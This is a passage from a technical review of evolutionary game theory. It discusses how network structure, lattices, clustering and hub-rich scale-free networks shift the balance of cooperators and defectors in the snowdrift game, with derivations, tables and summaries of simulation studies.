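The last row is doubtful because the equation assumes that all communities change at the same speed. Speed does not affect the equilibrium when everyone has the same degree, but it does when selection acts in different directions in different communities. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Variable Games in Structured Populations* (Pi, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full rate of change for death-birth updating with equal degrees and accumulated payoffs. In the scaled game, this rate is proportional to (k + 1)(k − 2)²/(k(k − 1)),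 which is about seven times as high for seven neighbours as for three. Under death-birth updating, a player's influence on ω is also proportional to its degree.

If enough links join the communities to keep their cooperator fractions equal, each Δ_k should be weighted by population share, degree and speed. The half-and-half network then settles at a cooperator fraction of 0.84 instead of full cooperation. The equal-degree formula gives 0.92 when everyone has five neighbours, so unequal degrees lower cooperation in this example. Cassese reports that simulations suggest the equation is usually close even for populations without such communities, but offers no proof.

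### Average degree and variance

Other researchers looked for a rule that doesn't assume the network has communities. *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* (Nowak, Tarnita and Antal, 2010) had no analytical results for networks with unequal degrees, but simulations suggested that the equal-degree results sometimes still hold if the average degree replaces k. Chen notes that Ohtsuki and Nowak conjectured the same for their replicator equation.

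*Replicator dynamics on heterogeneous networks* (2025) derives a replicator equation for pairwise comparison under weak selection, with modified payoffs that depend on the average and variance of the degrees. Simulations on several kinds of network, including scale-free ones, agreed well with the equation. Strong heterogeneity in degree can favour the strategy that gives the highest payoff when everyone plays it, which in the snowdrift game is cooperation.

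The pair approximation from the previous section shows how the variance can enter. Let m be the average degree and v the variance, and suppose that payoffs accumulate and that the degrees of neighbours are unrelated. Local copying then makes neighbours alike to the same extent as on an equal-degree network with k = m, so q(C|C) − q(C|D) = 1/(m − 1). But the players who compare payoffs sit at the ends of links, and hubs have many links. A player at the end of a random link has m + v/m neighbours on average, or κ = m + v/m − 1 besides the one it is competing with. Setting the payoffs of a cooperator and a neighbouring defector equal gives

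Δ = (a − 2r)/(κ − a), with a = κ/(m − 1).

Here a is the number of additional neighbours who share a competitor's strategy because of local copying. It equals 1 when all degrees are equal and rises with the variance in degree. Copying benefits a cooperating hub because the neighbours who copy it then cooperate with it, while a defecting hub earns nothing from neighbours who copy it.

With four neighbours on average and r = 0.7, where the replicator prediction is 0.30, the formula gives:

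| Variance of degree | Standard deviation | Fraction of cooperators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.28 |
| 12 | 3.5 | 0.45 |
| 36 | 6 | 0.63 |

The shift changes from downward to upward when a exceeds 2r. If players average their payoffs, the variance drops out and the calculation gives the equal-degree formula with k = m, as in the conjecture. So under pairwise comparison, hubs raise cooperation in this approximation only if players add up the payoffs from all their games. The approximation requires selection to be weak even for the largest hub, whose total payoff may be hundreds of times that of an ordinary player.

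### How long the mixture lasts on a scale-free network

These formulas describe very large populations. For finite populations, Assaf and Mobilia calculated how hubs affect the time until chance eliminates one strategy. Each update in their model uses a randomly chosen link. If the link joins a cooperator and a defector, one of them reproduces at a rate proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces the other. A player's fitness depends on its payoff from that meeting, relative to what a random member of the whole population would have received in its place.

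They simulated 10,000 players on a scale-free network with exponent 3. At the start, the players with above-average degree cooperated and the others defected. The cooperator fractions among players of different degrees quickly became nearly equal. They then moved together towards the replicator prediction, on a time scale of 1/s, where s is the selection strength. One variable is therefore enough for the slow part of the process. For the scaled snowdrift game, their effective diffusion equation has the form

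dω/dt = s_eff ω(1 − ω)(1 − r − ω) + noise,

where the variance of the noise is proportional to ω(1 − ω)/N_eff. With μ₂ and μ₃ as the averages of k² and k³, the effective selection strength and population size are

s_eff = s μ₂/μ₁² and N_eff = N μ₁³/μ₃.

Apart from the noise, this is the replicator equation at a different speed, so the long-lived mixture stays at 1 − r, with zero shift. The model's assumptions largely determine this result, because fitness depends on the cooperator fraction in the whole population and the derivation ignores the correlations between neighbours that produced the shifts in the equal-degree theory.

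The network does change how long the mixture lasts. Hubs take part in many updates, which strengthens selection, but a single hub changing strategy also moves ω a long way, which strengthens the noise. The logarithm of the expected time until one strategy disappears grows in proportion to

N_eff s_eff = sN μ₁μ₂/μ₃.

For a network with exponent ν between 2 and 3, the largest hubs dominate both μ₂ and μ₃, so the ratio μ₂/μ₃ shrinks like one over the largest degree. The largest degree grows as N^(1/(ν − 1)), so the logarithm of the time grows only as N^((ν − 2)/(ν − 1)). The time therefore grows as a stretched exponential, meaning the exponential of N raised to a power below 1.

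| Network | Logarithm of the time grows as | Its increase from N = 10,000 to 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete, or ν above 4 | N | 100-fold |
| ν = 3.5 | N^(4/5) | 40-fold |
| ν = 3 | √N ln N | 15-fold |
| ν = 2.5 | N^(1/3) | 4.6-fold |

Simulations with 400 to 4,000 players followed these growth laws for all three exponents. Assaf and Mobilia rescaled the results for each selection strength by a constant, so the simulations tested how the times grow with N, not their absolute values. They also found stretched exponentials under several other update rules.

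### Takeover conditions and equilibrium levels

Researchers mostly use coalescent theory to study a different question, which is whether a single, randomly placed cooperator has a better than 1/N chance of taking over. *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) answers it for any two-player, two-strategy game on any network, under death-birth updating with averaged payoffs and weak selection. The condition it derives uses the expected times for random walkers to meet, which measure how far back players' strategies share an ancestor. Meeting times for pairs of walkers are enough for the donation game, a prisoner's dilemma in which a cooperator gives up c so that its partner gains b, but the snowdrift game also requires meeting times for triples because S + T differs from R + P.

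In the snowdrift game on a complete network, cooperators exceed the 1/N benchmark when b/c is greater than (5N − 4)/(4(N − 2)), or about 1.25 in a large population. On a Barabási-Albert network with an average degree of about six, the threshold is 1.15, and simulations with ten million runs agreed closely. Zhang and colleagues also calculated thresholds for five real social networks of 24 to 62 members, including networks of monkeys, dolphins and karate club members.

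These thresholds don't give the fraction of cooperators at a mixed equilibrium. In the complete network, b/c = 1.25 corresponds to r = 2/3, where the replicator equation predicts one third cooperators. Selection therefore "favours cooperation" in this sense even in a well-mixed population where up to two thirds of players defect. The shift in such a population is zero by definition.

The same relationship holds in Pi and colleagues' formulas for networks with equal degrees. In the snowdrift game, a single cooperator takes over with probability above 1/N exactly when cooperators make up more than one third of the mixed equilibrium. Cooperators are likelier to take over than defectors exactly when they make up more than half of it. With four neighbours, the equilibrium reaches these thresholds at r = 0.97 and r = 0.83. Both conditions hold whether the population settles at 55 percent cooperators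 or at 95 percent.

If the one-third relationship also holds on the Barabási-Albert network, the equilibrium fraction of cooperators is one third at the threshold b/c = 1.15. This threshold corresponds to r ≈ 0.77, where the replicator equation predicts a fraction of 0.23, so the network would raise it by about 0.10. On a large equal-degree network with six neighbours, the fraction already reaches one third at b/c = 1.08. This would mean that hubs weaken the upward shift under death-birth updating with averaged payoffs.

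In *Evolutionary dynamics of pairwise and group cooperation in heterogeneous social networks*, Wang, Yi and colleagues (2025) describe a similar effect in the donation game. For a given average degree, cooperation needs a higher benefit-to-cost ratio when degrees are unequal. They found that weakening ties between hubs and strengthening ties between poorly connected players can reverse this disadvantage.

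Takeover formulas also assume selection so weak that chance removes one strategy before a lasting mixture can form, whereas a lasting mixture requires N_eff s_eff to be large. The exact calculations also take more computation than simulation, which a laptop can do for 160,000 players. According to Wang, Li and Szolnoki, the equations for pairs of walkers involve an N² × N² matrix, and the largest population analyzed this way in the literature has about 5,000 players.

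### Strong selection

Weak-selection results do not reliably predict what happens under strong selection. Roca and colleagues tested different selection strengths on clustered lattices and scale-free networks and found that the outcomes are not comparable, because weak selection suppresses much of the network's influence. Exact calculation at any selection strength is feasible only for special networks such as stars, where every player except the hub is linked only to the hub.

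*On the Structure and Stability of Boundary Mixed Steady States* (Mocenni, Moraes and Santos, 2026) studies a model without weak selection in which each node is a subpopulation with its own cooperator fraction. It proves that if some nodes are pure (all cooperators or all defectors) and others mixed, the state is unstable whenever mixed nodes are linked to each other. Two linked nodes playing the snowdrift game show why. If cooperation rises slightly in one, defection gives the higher payoff in the other, so cooperation falls there, which raises it further in the first. One node ends up with only cooperators and the other with only defectors, so half the population cooperates whatever the value of r. A star with one hub and nine other nodes can end at 10 or 90 percent cooperators, depending on where it starts. Strategies do not spread between nodes in this model, so these levels do not apply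 to populations whose members copy their neighbours.

Several approximations cover part of the gap:

- *Evolutionary games on networks with negative edge-based environmental feedback* (2026) uses pair approximation at finite selection strength. On sparser networks it predicts simulations better than a theory that ignores network structure, but the game changes in response to the players' actions.
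- *Network games with heterogeneous players* (2026) estimates strategy frequencies under best reply on arbitrary networks, including for players who prefer the opposite of their neighbours' moves. It replaces the strategies of a player's neighbours with population-wide frequencies, and so leaves out the local differences that hubs create.
- Devlin and Treloar (2009), in *Evolution of Cooperation through the Heterogeneity of Random Networks*, found that a standardised variance of the degrees accurately predicts the success of cooperators, but in the prisoner's dilemma.

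None of these results gives a tested formula for the balance of cooperators and defectors in the snowdrift game when degrees are very unequal and selection is strong. The evidence for that case comes from simulations.

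## Simulations on lattices and other networks with equal degrees

Simulations can handle strong selection, for which there are few theoretical formulas. When every player has the same number of neighbours, the network has no hubs, so simulations can isolate the effect of a small neighbourhood. On lattices under the replicator rule, the fraction of cooperators is below the replicator prediction at most values of r, and cooperators die out well before the cost of the work reaches its benefit. This reduction in cooperation comes partly from having few neighbours and partly from the triangles in many lattices.

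### Hauert and Doebeli's lattices

By 2004, many researchers believed that placing players on a lattice helps cooperators, because cooperators had survived in clusters in simulations of the prisoner's dilemma. Hauert and Doebeli simulated the snowdrift game instead, in *Spatial structure often inhibits the evolution of cooperation in the snowdrift game* (2004). Cooperation seemed easier to sustain in this game, since its cooperators persist even in a well-mixed population.

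The EvoLudo tutorial that accompanies the paper describes the set-up. Players fill every site of a lattice and play the scaled game with their three, four, six or eight nearest neighbours, depending on the lattice. They follow the variant of the replicator rule in which all neighbours compete at once for a player's place. If the neighbours succeed with probabilities w₁, w₂ and so on, the player keeps its place with probability (1 − w₁)(1 − w₂)…, with one factor for each neighbour.

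When r is very small, the lattice has more cooperators than the replicator equation predicts. At higher r it has fewer, and at the highest values it has none. Hauert gives figures for a square lattice of 100 × 100 players with four neighbours each. At r = 0.6, the replicator equation predicts 40 percent cooperators, but only about 20 percent of the players on the lattice cooperate. Cooperators disappear above r ≈ 0.68, although the replicator equation still predicts 32 percent at that value.

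Doebeli and Hauert report that the result is robust to changes in neighbourhood size and update rule. In their review they use the plain replicator rule and get similar curves whether players update their strategies all at once or one at a time. The claim holds for rules of this kind but not for all rules, since Killingback and Doebeli found the opposite effect in 1996 when players copied their best neighbour.

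Roca and colleagues independently confirmed the 2004 curve by rerunning the game on the eight-neighbour lattice for 10,000 time steps. They found that the shift changes from upward to downward near r = 0.15. The long runs matter because shorter ones can end before the population settles. *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation* (Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez, 2008) criticised an earlier lattice study by Hauert for stopping after 48 time steps, when a population of that size needs well over 1,000.

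For pairwise comparison, the weak-selection formula predicts that the lattice raises cooperation up to r = 0.5 and lowers it beyond that. With strong selection, the switch happens at a much lower r, so the lattice lowers cooperation over most of the range of r.

Hauert suggests that the lattice results may match animal behaviour. Meerkats lose little by giving alarm calls, and the calls are very common. Musk oxen fight over high stakes, and their fights often escalate. Both observations agree with the lattice results, but they are weak evidence for an effect of space, because the well-mixed game also predicts more cooperation when r is low.

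### Thin, branching clusters

In *Invasion and expansion of cooperators in lattice populations*, Fu, Nowak and Hauert (2010) studied the characteristic patterns that surviving cooperators form on the eight-neighbour lattice. Players accumulated payoffs and revised their strategies one at a time under the replicator rule. The simulations started with a small square block of cooperators in a population of defectors. The mix of cooperators and defectors near the block settled quickly. Cooperators then expanded outwards at a steady speed, so their number grew in proportion to the square of time until they reached the edge of the lattice.

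To describe the shape of a cluster, they count the links I between cooperators inside it and the links O from its members to defectors outside. The measure is

g = (2I − O)/(2I + O).

Each inner link counts twice because it gives the players at both ends a cooperating neighbour. A lone cooperator has g = −1, and a long line of cooperators one player wide has g = −0.5, since each member has two cooperating neighbours and six defecting ones. A three-by-three block has 20 inner links and 32 outer ones, so g = 0.11. For very large solid blocks, g is close to 1. The average of g over all clusters, weighted by size, is 2q(C|C) − 1, where q(C|C) is the probability that a cooperator's neighbour also cooperates. A negative g therefore means that cooperators meet defectors more often than they meet each other.

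As r rises, the pattern and the fraction of cooperators change together:

| Cost ratio r | Pattern | Fraction of cooperators |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | One connected cluster with isolated specks of defectors | Close to 1, above the replicator prediction |
| 0.1 to 0.35 | Still one connected cluster; g turns negative near 0.32 | Falls below the prediction |
| 0.35 to 0.68 | Many small, branching clusters | Below the prediction, often by more than 0.1 |
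| 0.68 to 0.78 | Mostly single cooperators and pairs | Falls more steeply |
| Above 0.78 | No cooperators | 0, against a prediction of up to 0.22 |

Fu and colleagues call a negative g negative assortment, but the name can mislead. In a well-mixed population at equilibrium, a cooperator's partner cooperates with probability 1 − r, so g would be 1 − 2r, which is negative whenever r is above one half. A negative g at r = 0.7 is therefore not evidence that cooperators avoid each other. The value of r at which g changes sign is more informative. On the lattice this is r = 0.32, where half of a cooperator's neighbours cooperate, compared with 68 percent of its partners in a well-mixed population. The lattice figure is lower partly because there are fewer cooperators overall and partly because of how they are arranged.

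An EvoLudo simulation shows how the branches form. It starts with a broad, straight-edged stripe of cooperators, at a value of r near the extinction threshold. The stripe expands at first, but once its edge becomes irregular, defectors break in and reduce it to a skeleton of branches.

The payoffs on the eight-neighbour lattice at r = 0.7 explain both stages. A cooperator on a straight edge has five cooperating neighbours and three defecting ones, and earns 5 + 3 × 0.3 = 5.9. The defector facing it has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3 × 1.7 = 5.1, so it may switch to cooperation. If it does, it sticks out from the edge and earns only 4.5, because five of its neighbours defect. The defector beside it now has four cooperating neighbours and earns 6.8, while no cooperator near it earns more than 6.6. Every advance by cooperators creates defectors who earn more than the cooperators around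 them, and those cooperators start to copy the defectors.

In the prisoner's dilemma, clusters stay compact. Fu and colleagues found that g remains above 0.5 in this game for as long as cooperators survive, so each cooperator has at least three cooperating neighbours for every defecting one. In *Cooperate with thy neighbour?*, a commentary on the 2004 paper, Taylor and Day (2004) placed the change from compact to finger-like clusters at the point where cost equals benefit and one game turns into the other. They called the transition perplexing. Roca and colleagues objected that neither the payoffs nor the equilibria change abruptly at that boundary, so nothing would cause a sudden change in how clusters behave.

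The measurements of g support this objection. The shape of the clusters changes gradually within the snowdrift game, and cooperators on the eight-neighbour lattice disappear by r = 0.78, well below r = 1, where cost equals benefit. The compact clusters come from prisoner's dilemmas with different payoffs, in which the cost of cooperating is at most about 15 percent of the benefit.

Fu and colleagues suggest that biologists could use the patterns to tell which game microbes are playing. Compact patches would point to the prisoner's dilemma and filaments to the snowdrift game. This could be useful because payoffs are hard to measure in living populations, but it would work only when cooperation is fairly costly. At low cost, cooperators form one large connected cluster in both games.

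### The extinction threshold

The value of r at which cooperators die out on the eight-neighbour lattice follows from comparing two payoffs. A lone cooperator among defectors earns 1 − r from each of its eight neighbours, or 8(1 − r) in total. Each defector beside it earns 1 + r from the cooperator and nothing from anyone else. The cooperator earns at least as much as its neighbours if

8(1 − r) ≥ 1 + r, or r ≤ 7/9 ≈ 0.78.

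Cooperators die out above the threshold of 7/9. Just above it, the replicator equation still predicts that 22 percent of the population will cooperate, so the shift there is −0.22.

Under the replicator rule, nobody copies a neighbour who earned less. If r is below 7/9 and only one cooperator is left, no defector can replace it, but its neighbours can copy it. The size of the founding group should therefore not matter. Fu and colleagues confirmed this with 1,000 runs started from blocks of 3 × 3, 5 × 5 and 15 × 15 cooperators. For every block size, cooperators stopped surviving near r = 0.78. In the prisoner's dilemma, the size of the founding group does matter a great deal, and close to the extinction threshold cooperators need a cluster of about 60 to survive.

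With k neighbours, the same comparison gives a threshold of (k − 1)/(k + 1). Hauert and Miękisz found the same value in their model without a network, in which each player's partners include the one with whom it compares payoffs. The values agree because, in both models, a rare cooperator plays k defectors, while the defector that competes with it plays one cooperator and k − 1 defectors.

With four neighbours, the formula gives a threshold of r = 0.6, but cooperators on the square lattice last until r is about 0.68. Hauert attributes the difference to larger patches of cooperators. In a pair of adjacent cooperators, for example, each earns 1 + 3(1 − r). The two have no neighbours in common, so each defector beside them touches only one cooperator and still earns 1 + r. Each cooperator therefore earns more than the surrounding defectors up to r = 0.75. The observed threshold lies between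 this value and the 0.6 for a lone cooperator.

On the eight-neighbour lattice, pairs do worse than single cooperators. Each member of a pair earns 1 + 7(1 − r), but a defector next to both members earns 2(1 + r), which is more when r is above 2/3. A lone cooperator can then become part of a pair, but the pair tends to lose a member soon afterwards. This probably explains why Fu and colleagues saw mostly single cooperators and pairs at r = 0.7, and why the fraction of cooperators falls more steeply from about r = 0.68. It also explains why the lone-cooperator estimate is accurate with eight neighbours and too low with four.

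Rare cooperators survive at higher values of r when selection is weak. Under the pairwise comparison formula, they survive up to r = 0.75 with four neighbours and 0.875 with eight.

Pair approximation does not reproduce the threshold under the replicator rule. In Fu and colleagues' calculations, it predicts the shape of clusters well at lower r but wrongly predicts that cooperators survive at every r below 1. A version that accounts for triangles is only slightly more accurate and still places the threshold too high.

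### Few neighbours and clustering

An eight-neighbour lattice differs from a complete network both in having few neighbours per player and in its clustering. To separate the two effects, Roca and colleagues ran the same games on lattices and on random regular graphs with the same degree. They varied S and T independently in steps of 0.05 and averaged 100 runs for each pair of values. Under the replicator rule, both kinds of network lowered cooperation in the snowdrift game:

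| Degree | Clustering of the lattice | Random regular graph | Lattice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | Small fall | Similar to the random graph, slightly larger |
| 6 | 0.40 | Smaller fall | Larger than on the random graph, mainly at low S |
| 8 | 0.43 | Smaller still | Larger than on the random graph, mainly at low S |

Cooperation falls on the random graphs because each player has few neighbours. As under weak selection, defectors gain from playing against the cooperators they compete with, and this effect weakens as the number of neighbours rises.

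On lattices the effect does not fade in this way, and Roca and colleagues attribute the difference to clustering. Going from four to eight neighbours on a square lattice therefore introduces clustering while weakening the other cause. This is why cooperators can survive up to a higher r on the eight-neighbour lattice than on the four-neighbour lattice, yet still be fewer than on a random graph of the same degree.

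Clustering matters because neighbours in a triangle share a third player. On the eight-neighbour lattice, a cooperator and the defector next to it have, on average, three of their seven other neighbours in common. If a shared neighbour cooperates, it gives the cooperator 1 and the defector 1 + r. If it defects, it gives the cooperator 1 − r and the defector nothing. When a fraction y of the shared neighbours cooperate, the cooperator's advantage per shared neighbour is

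y × 1 + (1 − y)(1 − r) − y(1 + r) = (1 − r) − y.

This is the payoff difference from the replicator equation, with the local fraction of cooperators, y, in place of the fraction in the whole population. Suppose r = 0.5 and 70 percent of the shared neighbours cooperate. The defector then earns an average of 0.2 more per shared neighbour than the cooperator, and the cooperator may switch to defection, even if cooperators are rare elsewhere. Defection is therefore more profitable along the edge of a group of cooperators, and the group breaks up before it can grow.

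Roca and colleagues derive the direction of the shift from this. Change stops when the local fraction of cooperators equals the replicator prediction. If copying makes the local fraction higher than the fraction in the whole population, the population settles at a fraction below the prediction. The argument assumes, as a simplification, that a cooperator and a neighbouring defector have the same surroundings, which is exactly true only of the neighbours they share. It is therefore most convincing for lattices with many triangles, where the effect is also strongest.

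In the stag hunt, the same local crowding helps cooperators. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, so each player's best move is to match the other's. With R = 1 and P = 0, this means S is below 0 and T is below 1. The cooperator's advantage per shared neighbour is then y(1 − T) + (1 − y)S, which rises with y. Roca and colleagues show an example with S = −0.65 and T = 0.65, where the advantage is y − 0.65. A well-mixed population that starts with 50 percent cooperators ends in full defection because the tipping point is 65 percent. On the eight-neighbour lattice, some neighbourhoods start with more than 65 percent cooperators by chance, and cooperation spreads from them until everyone cooperates.

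Triangles keep this growth going. A player who copies a cooperator at the edge of a dense group is usually linked to several other members of the group, so the new cooperator has many cooperating neighbours. In the stag hunt this protects the new cooperator and lets the group grow further, but in the snowdrift game it raises the payoff of nearby defectors.

On lattices with triangles, cooperators gain much more in the stag hunt than they lose in the snowdrift game. Roca and colleagues explain that clusters in the stag hunt can spread across the whole population, whereas those in the snowdrift game break up early, which limits how much they can change the mixture of cooperators and defectors.

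The comparison also settles an older disagreement. Cohen and colleagues found that random networks support as much cooperation as lattices, while Ifti and colleagues concluded that clustering sustains cooperation. Cohen's group used lattices with four neighbours per node, which have no triangles, while Ifti's group used lattices with eight, which do have them.

### Small-world networks

Human and animal networks are rarely as regular as a lattice. Many have a lot of triangles but also a few long-distance links, so that a short chain of links connects any two members. Researchers call these small-world networks and usually build them by moving some links of a lattice or ring at random. The usual method also makes degrees unequal, so the rewired rings with averaged payoffs in a later section have both long-distance links and unequal degrees.

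Roca and colleagues kept every player's degree fixed while they reshuffled links. When they reshuffled the eight-neighbour lattice with a probability of 0.01, the fraction of cooperators was nearly the same as on the original lattice for each of the four update rules they tried. The differences showed up only in averages over many games. Other reshuffling probabilities gave very similar results as long as the network kept its clustering.

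The long-distance links make the population settle sooner. But a few such links leave most triangles intact, and most players have the same kind of surroundings as on the lattice. For the snowdrift game under the replicator rule, the shift therefore depends much more on a network's triangles than on the average distance between its members.

The number of triangles does not always predict how the game turns out, however. In their review, Roca and colleagues describe networks made of small groups in which everyone is linked to everyone else, with only a few links between groups. These networks have high clustering, but games on them turn out much as they do on the four-neighbour lattice, which has no triangles. For clusters to spread, the triangles have to overlap in chains across the network. Lattices with six or eight neighbours have such chains, as do small-world networks built from them.

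### Players who cooperate with a probability

In all these simulations, each player either always cooperates or always defects. Players could instead cooperate with some probability p. This does not change the equilibrium in a well-mixed population, because only the overall frequency of cooperation matters there, but it can change whether a lattice raises or lowers cooperation.

A second EvoLudo tutorial simulates players who each cooperate with some probability p. A player's payoff is its average expected payoff against its neighbours. Offspring inherit their parent's p, which an occasional mutation raises or lowers slightly. If all players update at the same time, the average p settles near 10 percent, compared with 30 percent in a well-mixed population with the same payoffs. Cooperation also falls below the well-mixed level when players have fixed strategies.

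If players revise one at a time, the result reverses, and cooperation becomes more frequent than in a well-mixed population with the same payoffs. The tutorial's picture shows cooperation at 20 percent and still rising. For players with fixed strategies under the replicator rule, however, Roca and colleagues found nearly identical mixtures, and nearly identical paths towards them, whether players updated simultaneously or one at a time.

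The two sets of simulations also differ in their update rule. Small mutations change payoffs very little, and the replicator rule responds too slowly to such small differences, so Hauert used a rule based on the Fermi function, which amplifies them. The reversal can therefore be attributed only to the combination of variable p, this rule and one-at-a-time updating. The tutorial illustrates the reversal for a single set of payoffs and does not show how it varies with r, so it is unclear how widely it holds.

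The result also requires neighbours to play enough games for chance to average out. If each payoff comes from a single game, in which a player with p = 0.3 either cooperates or defects, the noise destroys the spatial pattern and cooperation returns to the well-mixed level.

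## Simulations on networks with hubs

On lattices and other networks with equal degrees, the replicator rule leaves fewer cooperators than the replicator equation predicts at most values of r. Hubs reverse this result if players add up the payoffs from all their games. In simulations on scale-free networks, cooperators dominate the snowdrift game whatever the temptation to defect, and on Barabási-Albert networks defectors can disappear. This happens because the players around a hub come to share its strategy, which raises the payoff of a cooperating hub but leaves a defecting hub with neighbours who add nothing to its payoff.

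### Four networks compared

In *Scale-free networks provide a unifying framework for the emergence of cooperation*, Santos and Pacheco (2005) simulated the snowdrift game on Barabási-Albert networks and found that cooperators dominated over the whole range of payoffs. In *Evolutionary dynamics of social dilemmas in structured heterogeneous populations*, Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts (2006) then compared four kinds of network with 10,000 players each. One was complete, and the other three had an average degree of 4.

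Half the players, chosen at random, started as cooperators. In each generation, every player played once with each neighbour and added up the payoffs, then all players revised their strategies at once under the replicator rule. After 10,000 generations, Santos and colleagues averaged the cooperator fraction over another 1,000. They ran 100 such simulations for each pair of S and T, with R = 1 and P = 0.

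| Network | Degree heterogeneity | Outcome in the snowdrift game |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | None | Coexistence, as the replicator equation predicts |
| Random, with most degrees close to the average | Small | More cooperators; defectors outnumber them only when T is large |
| Scale-free, randomly wired | Large | Cooperators dominate at every T above 1 |
| Barabási-Albert | Large, with the same degrees as the randomly wired network | Defectors disappear |

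The last row shows the largest possible upward shift. The scaled game lies along the edge of the region of payoffs that Santos and colleagues count as snowdrift games. When defectors disappear in this game, the shift equals r. At r = 0.9, for example, the cooperator fraction rises from 10 percent to 100 percent.

Chance alone can also eliminate a strategy, especially on scale-free networks, where Assaf and Mobilia found that mixtures last for a shorter time. It's unlikely to explain these results, though. If a population fluctuated around 10 percent cooperators until one strategy died out by chance, that strategy would nearly always be cooperation. But on the Barabási-Albert networks, defectors disappeared even at payoffs where the replicator equation predicts that they would be a large majority.

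Santos and colleagues got the same results in populations of about 100 to 100,000 players, although chance makes the outcome less clear in small ones. The results were also qualitatively the same when they updated players one at a time, or when they replaced the replicator rule's linear copying probability with other functions that are zero for lower-earning neighbours and rise with the payoff difference.

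### Raising heterogeneity at a fixed average degree

Players on a scale-free network with an average degree of 4 have far fewer neighbours on average than players on a complete network of 10,000, and their degrees are unequal. To isolate the effect of unequal degrees, Roca and colleagues kept the average degree at 8 and increased only the heterogeneity. They used the replicator rule and again started with 50 percent cooperators.

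The simulations used a random regular graph, an Erdős-Rényi network and a Barabási-Albert network. In an Erdős-Rényi network, links join randomly chosen pairs of players. When the average degree is 8, the variance of the degrees is also about 8, so most players have between 5 and 11 neighbours. In a Barabási-Albert network, the variance grows without limit as the network gets larger.

Cooperation in the snowdrift game rose clearly at each step. On the random regular graph it was slightly below the replicator prediction, but degree heterogeneity raised it above that prediction. The weak-selection approximation for accumulated payoffs predicts the same effect.

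Roca and colleagues report that the effect in the snowdrift game depends little on average degree. They note similar results for Klemm-Eguíluz networks, which are also scale-free, and for scale-free networks with added clustering, which raises cooperation further. Heterogeneity had a weaker effect in the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma.

### Why hubs end up cooperating

When every player in a network has the same number of neighbours, players using the replicator rule in the snowdrift game keep switching between cooperation and defection. Roca and colleagues explain that hubs tend to stop switching and settle on cooperation. A hub plays more games than its neighbours, so it usually earns more whichever strategy it uses, and they copy it. The effect of this copying depends on the hub's strategy.

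At r = 0.5, the payoffs are R = 1, S = 0.5, T = 1.5 and P = 0. The total payoff of a hub with 50 neighbours is then:

| Cooperating neighbours | Payoff of a cooperating hub | Payoff of a defecting hub |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 75 |
| 40 | 45 | 60 |
| 25 | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| 10 | 30 | 15 |
| 0 | 25 | 0 |

If half of its neighbours cooperate at the start, the hub earns 37.5 with either strategy. Its payoff then changes as its neighbours copy it. A defecting hub loses 1.5 for each neighbour that switches to defection, and its payoff approaches zero, while a cooperating hub gains 0.5 for each neighbour that switches to cooperation. A defecting hub can earn more than a cooperating one for a while, but its success leads the cooperators it depends on to defect.

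The bottom row shows that a cooperating hub still earns 25 when all of its neighbours defect. An ordinary defector with four neighbours earns at most 6, when all four cooperate. Under the replicator rule, players copy only those who earn more, so the hub will not copy these defectors. Usually, only another hub could earn enough to turn it into a defector.

But the defectors around the hub can copy it. In the version of the replicator rule that Santos and colleagues used, the probability of copying is the payoff difference divided by the product of the larger of the two degrees and the largest payoff difference possible in one game. For the defector who earns 6, this is (25 − 6)/(50 × 1.5), or about 0.25. The defector compares itself with the hub in one generation out of four on average, so it switches with a probability of about 6 percent per generation. When nearly all of the hub's neighbours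 cooperate, the hub's payoff is close to 50, and a remaining defector of this kind switches with a probability of almost 15 percent per generation.

Ordinary players who copy a cooperating hub may earn less after switching. If all four of a player's neighbours cooperate, that player earns 6 by defecting and only 4 by cooperating. It still copies the hub because the imitation rule compares total payoffs, and the hub's total is high mainly because it plays so many games. The rise in cooperation therefore depends on imitation and on accumulated payoffs. Averaging the payoffs, or deducting some payoff for each contact, can remove the hub's advantage.

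### The minimum payoff of a cooperating hub

A cooperating hub with k neighbours earns at least kS. A defector with m neighbours earns at most mT. The hub is therefore certain to earn more if

k/m > T/S = (1 + r)/(1 − r).

The number of neighbours a cooperating hub needs to out-earn every defector with four neighbours rises steeply with r. The table below gives this number and the expected number of players with at least that many neighbours on a Barabási-Albert network of 10,000 players with an average degree of 4.

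| Cost ratio r | T/S | Degree needed | Players with at least this degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 5 | 2,000 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 8 | 830 |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 13 | 330 |
| 0.7 | 5.7 | 23 | 110 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 77 | 10 |

Even at r = 0.9, about ten players are safe from every defector with four neighbours. At r = 0.99, a hub would need almost 800 neighbours for the same safety, but the largest hub on such a network typically has about 250. At such high costs, hubs must already have some cooperating neighbours to spread cooperation.

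The general condition appears in Brask and Brask (2019), in *Connected cooperators and Trojan horses*. Take a cooperator with d neighbours, n of whom cooperate, and a defector with n′ cooperating neighbours. In the scaled game, the cooperator earns more if

d(1 − r) + nr > n′(1 + r).

Every neighbour adds at least 1 − r to the cooperator's payoff, so a high enough degree can make up for having few cooperating neighbours. As r approaches 1, this advantage disappears, and the cooperator needs more than twice as many cooperating neighbours as the defector to earn more.

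The minimum payoff of a cooperating hub is positive only if S is above 0. Brask and Brask also study a borderline prisoner's dilemma with R = 1 and S = P = 0, where the condition reduces to n > Tn′. The cooperator's degree no longer appears in it, so a hub gains nothing from neighbours who defect. If S is negative, each additional defecting neighbour lowers the hub's payoff. At S = −0.5, a cooperating hub whose 50 neighbours all defect earns −25.

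S is positive in every snowdrift game with P = 0, but negative in the stag hunt and the usual prisoner's dilemma. Roca and colleagues therefore expect hubs to help cooperation mainly in the snowdrift game. Simulations by Santos and colleagues support this. On randomly wired scale-free networks, a high T did little harm to cooperation, but a negative S remained a strong obstacle. Hubs still helped somewhat in the other two games, because a cooperating hub with many cooperating neighbours can earn a high payoff even when S is negative.

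### Links between hubs

For their 2006 comparison, Santos and colleagues made randomly wired scale-free networks by repeatedly swapping the ends of randomly chosen pairs of links in Barabási-Albert networks. The swaps changed who each player's neighbours were but not how many it had, so both types of network had the same degrees. Defectors could survive in the snowdrift game on the rewired networks but not on the originals, so variation in degree cannot explain the whole effect.

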